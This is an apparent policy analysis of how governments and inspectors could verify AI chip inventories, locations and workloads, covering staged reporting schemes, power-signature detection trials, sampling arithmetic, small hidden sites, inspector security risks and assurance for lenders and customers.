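Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out how a government could build up oversight of its own companies. Each requirement would start as simple notification and become stricter as models become more dangerous. Developers would first announce large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval. They would tell the government how they protect their sites and models, and later have to meet set standards. They would report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and auditors would later receive anonymised reports on how the biggest sites use their chips. Inspectors could then visit to check the reports against the machines. Developers would also share safety test results, which regulators might one day use to decide whether a model can be released. A company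 that refused to take part could lose access to large quantities of new chips.

Usage reports need not reveal much. In one proposal that Belfield cites, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips to learn whether they are in use, without learning anything about the work they are doing. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

When Belfield was writing in September 2024, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Current requirements cover only parts of the scheme.

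| Stage | Closest existing duty |
|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | Developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Information on protections | A California law that took effect in 2026 tells large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights |
| Notice of large sites | The EU collects yearly energy data from data centres of 500 kilowatts or more |
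| Usage reports and audits | Data centres with a special US export authorisation keep chip inventories and report twice a year |

The authorised data centres come closest to Belfield's third stage, but their inventories record which chips they hold, not what the chips compute. The British and EU security laws described earlier do not require reports on how computing power is used either. No government appears to require routine reports on what commercial AI data centres compute.

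### What inspectors could check, and how soon

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most detailed survey of possible checks. Scher and Thiergart consider a treaty between states such as the United States and China, either of which might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They rate a mechanism "high" if they know of no major technological hurdle, and "medium" if it needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

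| Mechanism | What it would show | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Who should have which chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | The declared chips are there | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitored entrances | No chips come or go unnoticed | High | Under 2 years |
| Secure identity inside each chip | A chip is not a forgery | High | 1–3 years |
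| Slow data links between small groups of chips | The groups cannot train a large model together | High | Under 1 year |
| Power "signatures" of approved work | The chips are still doing that work | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | The work took place as stated | Medium | 1–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart estimated the times by assuming that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

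A printed serial number can be copied, so a more secure way to identify a chip is to have it sign a message from the inspector with a secret key stored inside it. Many chips already have such a key, but it is unclear whether the key would be safe from a state that had the chip in its laboratory. Inspectors could also monitor the entrances to a site, as foreign inspectors did at missile plants under the START nuclear arms treaty. Cameras inside the halls could show whether anyone moved or altered the chips between visits.

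Inspectors can also check a chip's location from a distance. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia is planning such checks for cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date, and that they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. At that accuracy, the checks could detect that a chip had moved from Malaysia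 to China, but not that it had moved across town.

Checking what the chips compute is harder. One method is to re-run parts of a training run. The operator records the run's data, settings and intermediate results, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches in a data centre that both sides trust, then compare the results with the operator's records. Another method uses a power signature. An inspector reads the code once while measuring the power the chips draw, and afterwards checks only that the power draw still looks the same.

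### Trials of workload checks

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. Software that had learned from other disguises detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to the model with ordinary inference, and the software detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Detection rose to at least 98 per cent when they added a rule based on the brief dip in power as a model's weights change. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

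A chip's built-in sensors need no extra equipment, but an operator who controls the software can falsify their readings. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found that even with genuine readings, detection of hidden training fell from about 98 per cent overall to 43 per cent against the most effective disguise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the signature method on one H200. Software given recordings of only approved work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of hidden training. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden in a day of inference, typically within three seconds. But the method depends on an honest recording of the approved work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the software missed one kind of hidden training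 completely and gave no sign of a fault. False alarms could also be a problem at scale. The chip produced one in 8.8 hours, and at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour.

A simpler method would be to measure the whole site's power use with one meter. The chips in a large training run alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes. The best disguise hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. The disguise also meant that training an equally good model took roughly two to four times as much compute. Nobody has yet tested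 the method on the power supply of a real AI data centre.

Measuring the amount of hidden work is much harder than detecting training. An operator can run its declared work efficiently and use the electricity it saves for undeclared work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that, in the worst case, power readings from Nvidia's older A100 chips could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a number format that the chip handles faster. With the tightest extra restrictions, including re-running the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent.

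These methods are not ready for a large site. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would likewise require any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify to be switched off.

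### Inspecting a site with 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 current Nvidia chips, in about 1,400 racks drawing roughly 240 MW, and says it uses them only for inference. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the operator first sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet them. On arrival, the inspectors check the staff's identities. They pick chips at random from the list, find them, look for altered labels and check that the machines work. Verifying a running chip's identity cryptographically is slower but more reliable than reading its label. The inspectors photograph what they find and report any discrepancies.

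If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 declared chips are missing or fake, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 are missing or fake, the chance is 26 per cent. A clean result is therefore good evidence that nearly all the declared chips were there that day, but the operator could move them the following week unless someone monitors the entrances. Inspections need no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

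Counting the chips does not show what they are used for. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^15 operations a second per chip, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days, so more than 15 such runs would fit between two half-yearly reports. Even the tightest power checks would leave up to 5.9 per cent of the chips' rated capacity unaccounted for, which could be enough to complete one run in about 11 weeks.

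The count also covers only one site, whose 100,000 chips are half a per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has matched 15 per cent of the total to particular data centres and 15.7 million chips to an owner. They expect further work to trace many of the others but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough to fill ten sites of this size.

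The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, concentrated on the facilities it was supposed to inspect in Iraq and failed to detect a secret weapons programme there in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It learned from this failure and now draws on a much wider range of information about each country.

### Trade secrets and the risk from inspectors

Companies fear that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, and governments fear that a rival's inspectors will be spies. Scher and Thiergart reply that better technology can reduce the access inspectors need. Today, inspectors can classify the work by reading all the code, but they also see how the developer trains its models. Re-running the work in a trusted data centre could limit what they learn to a yes-or-no answer, but the two sides would first have to agree on hardware that neither could use to spy on the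 other.

Outside instruments reveal less than the code does, but researchers have used similar signals from chips to work out a model's structure and, in some cases, its weights. A meter that measures the whole site's power a few times a second would reveal much less than a fast probe on every chip. If the simulations hold up in real buildings, such a meter would be a sensible first instrument for a commercial site.

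Like outside evaluators, inspectors are a security risk, because they could steal secrets or plant a device. The SL5 draft's rules for visitors would reduce that risk. A register of chips and their locations would also help thieves, or an enemy choosing targets for drones.

Some checks can be done without letting inspectors into the most sensitive rooms. Inspectors can put power meters on the incoming supply. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device would make it harder to send out the results of hidden work, but would not make the work itself harder to do. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking the owner to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, a deadline that makes it difficult to bring a chip back from another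 country in time. This method would suit ordinary export checks better than a site holding frontier weights, whose owner would have to be sure that no keys or data left with the chip.

These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. A short escorted visit by a few vetted people adds little risk at a site that already employs hundreds. Permanent inspectors from a rival state would add much more, and a government would probably accept them only if it feared the rival's hidden work more than losing its own secrets.

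### Small sites and outdated thresholds

Critics also point out that someone evading the rules could use small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their large cooling plants. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites.

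Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so this could work well for new ones. It would help less with the millions already sold, but those will fall behind newer chips within several years. The slow data links in the table would also make it hard to train one model across separate groups of chips, although training methods that need less communication could make this easier.

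The size of a training run is a poor measure of danger if methods keep improving. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more compute, and he concedes that his scheme would be much less compelling otherwise. Kaplan's figures suggest that some leading models of 2026 already fall below the 10^26 threshold.

More efficient training methods also make a dangerous project easier to hide. A training run of 10^26 operations in 30 days needs about 39,000 current chips and 92 MW. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same result two years later would take about 1,100 chips and 2.6 MW, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, it would take about 4,900 chips and 12 MW.

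Regulators disagree about which way a compute threshold should move because they want it to serve different purposes. Belfield expected it to rise so that it would keep applying only to the few largest developers. It would have to fall to keep covering models of a given danger, and governments would then have to watch many more companies. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A threshold also misses the danger from further training of a finished model or from the way people use it. It is still an easy way to decide whom to question first, but models below it may need testing too.

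### Assurance for investors and customers

A chip count may be more useful to lenders than to governments. A company that lends against GPUs needs to know that the machines exist, work and do not already secure another loan. An inspection can confirm that they exist and work, and an ownership register that included loans could help show whether they are already pledged. The replica servers in the Super Micro case would have been worthless as collateral, so lenders, like export inspectors, need to tell real machines from copies.

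Investors in the building care more about whether the site will keep its permission to operate. An operator that can prove who uses its chips is less likely to lose its chip supply under the November export rule. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer, and these audits could serve as that proof. If an idle month at a one-gigawatt campus costs $0.7 billion, even a small reduction in the risk of a shutdown could pay for many audits.

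Customers gain less from inspections, because a chip count does not show whether the operator reads their data, and detailed usage reports could reveal their business to outsiders. They would gain more from technical proof that a particular model or program ran unaltered. Anthropic, for example, has a prototype for checking which weights produced an answer. Proof that no secret training took place mainly serves governments, which might keep the results to themselves.

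Publishing only whether a site passed or failed its audit could reassure investors and customers without revealing the details, if they trusted the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high ratings to many bad mortgage bonds while being paid by the banks that sold them. Auditors have a similar conflict of interest when AI companies choose and pay them. The US government does not yet accredit auditors for chip exports. If it did, and assigned them to sites itself, export officials and lenders could both use the same chip count.
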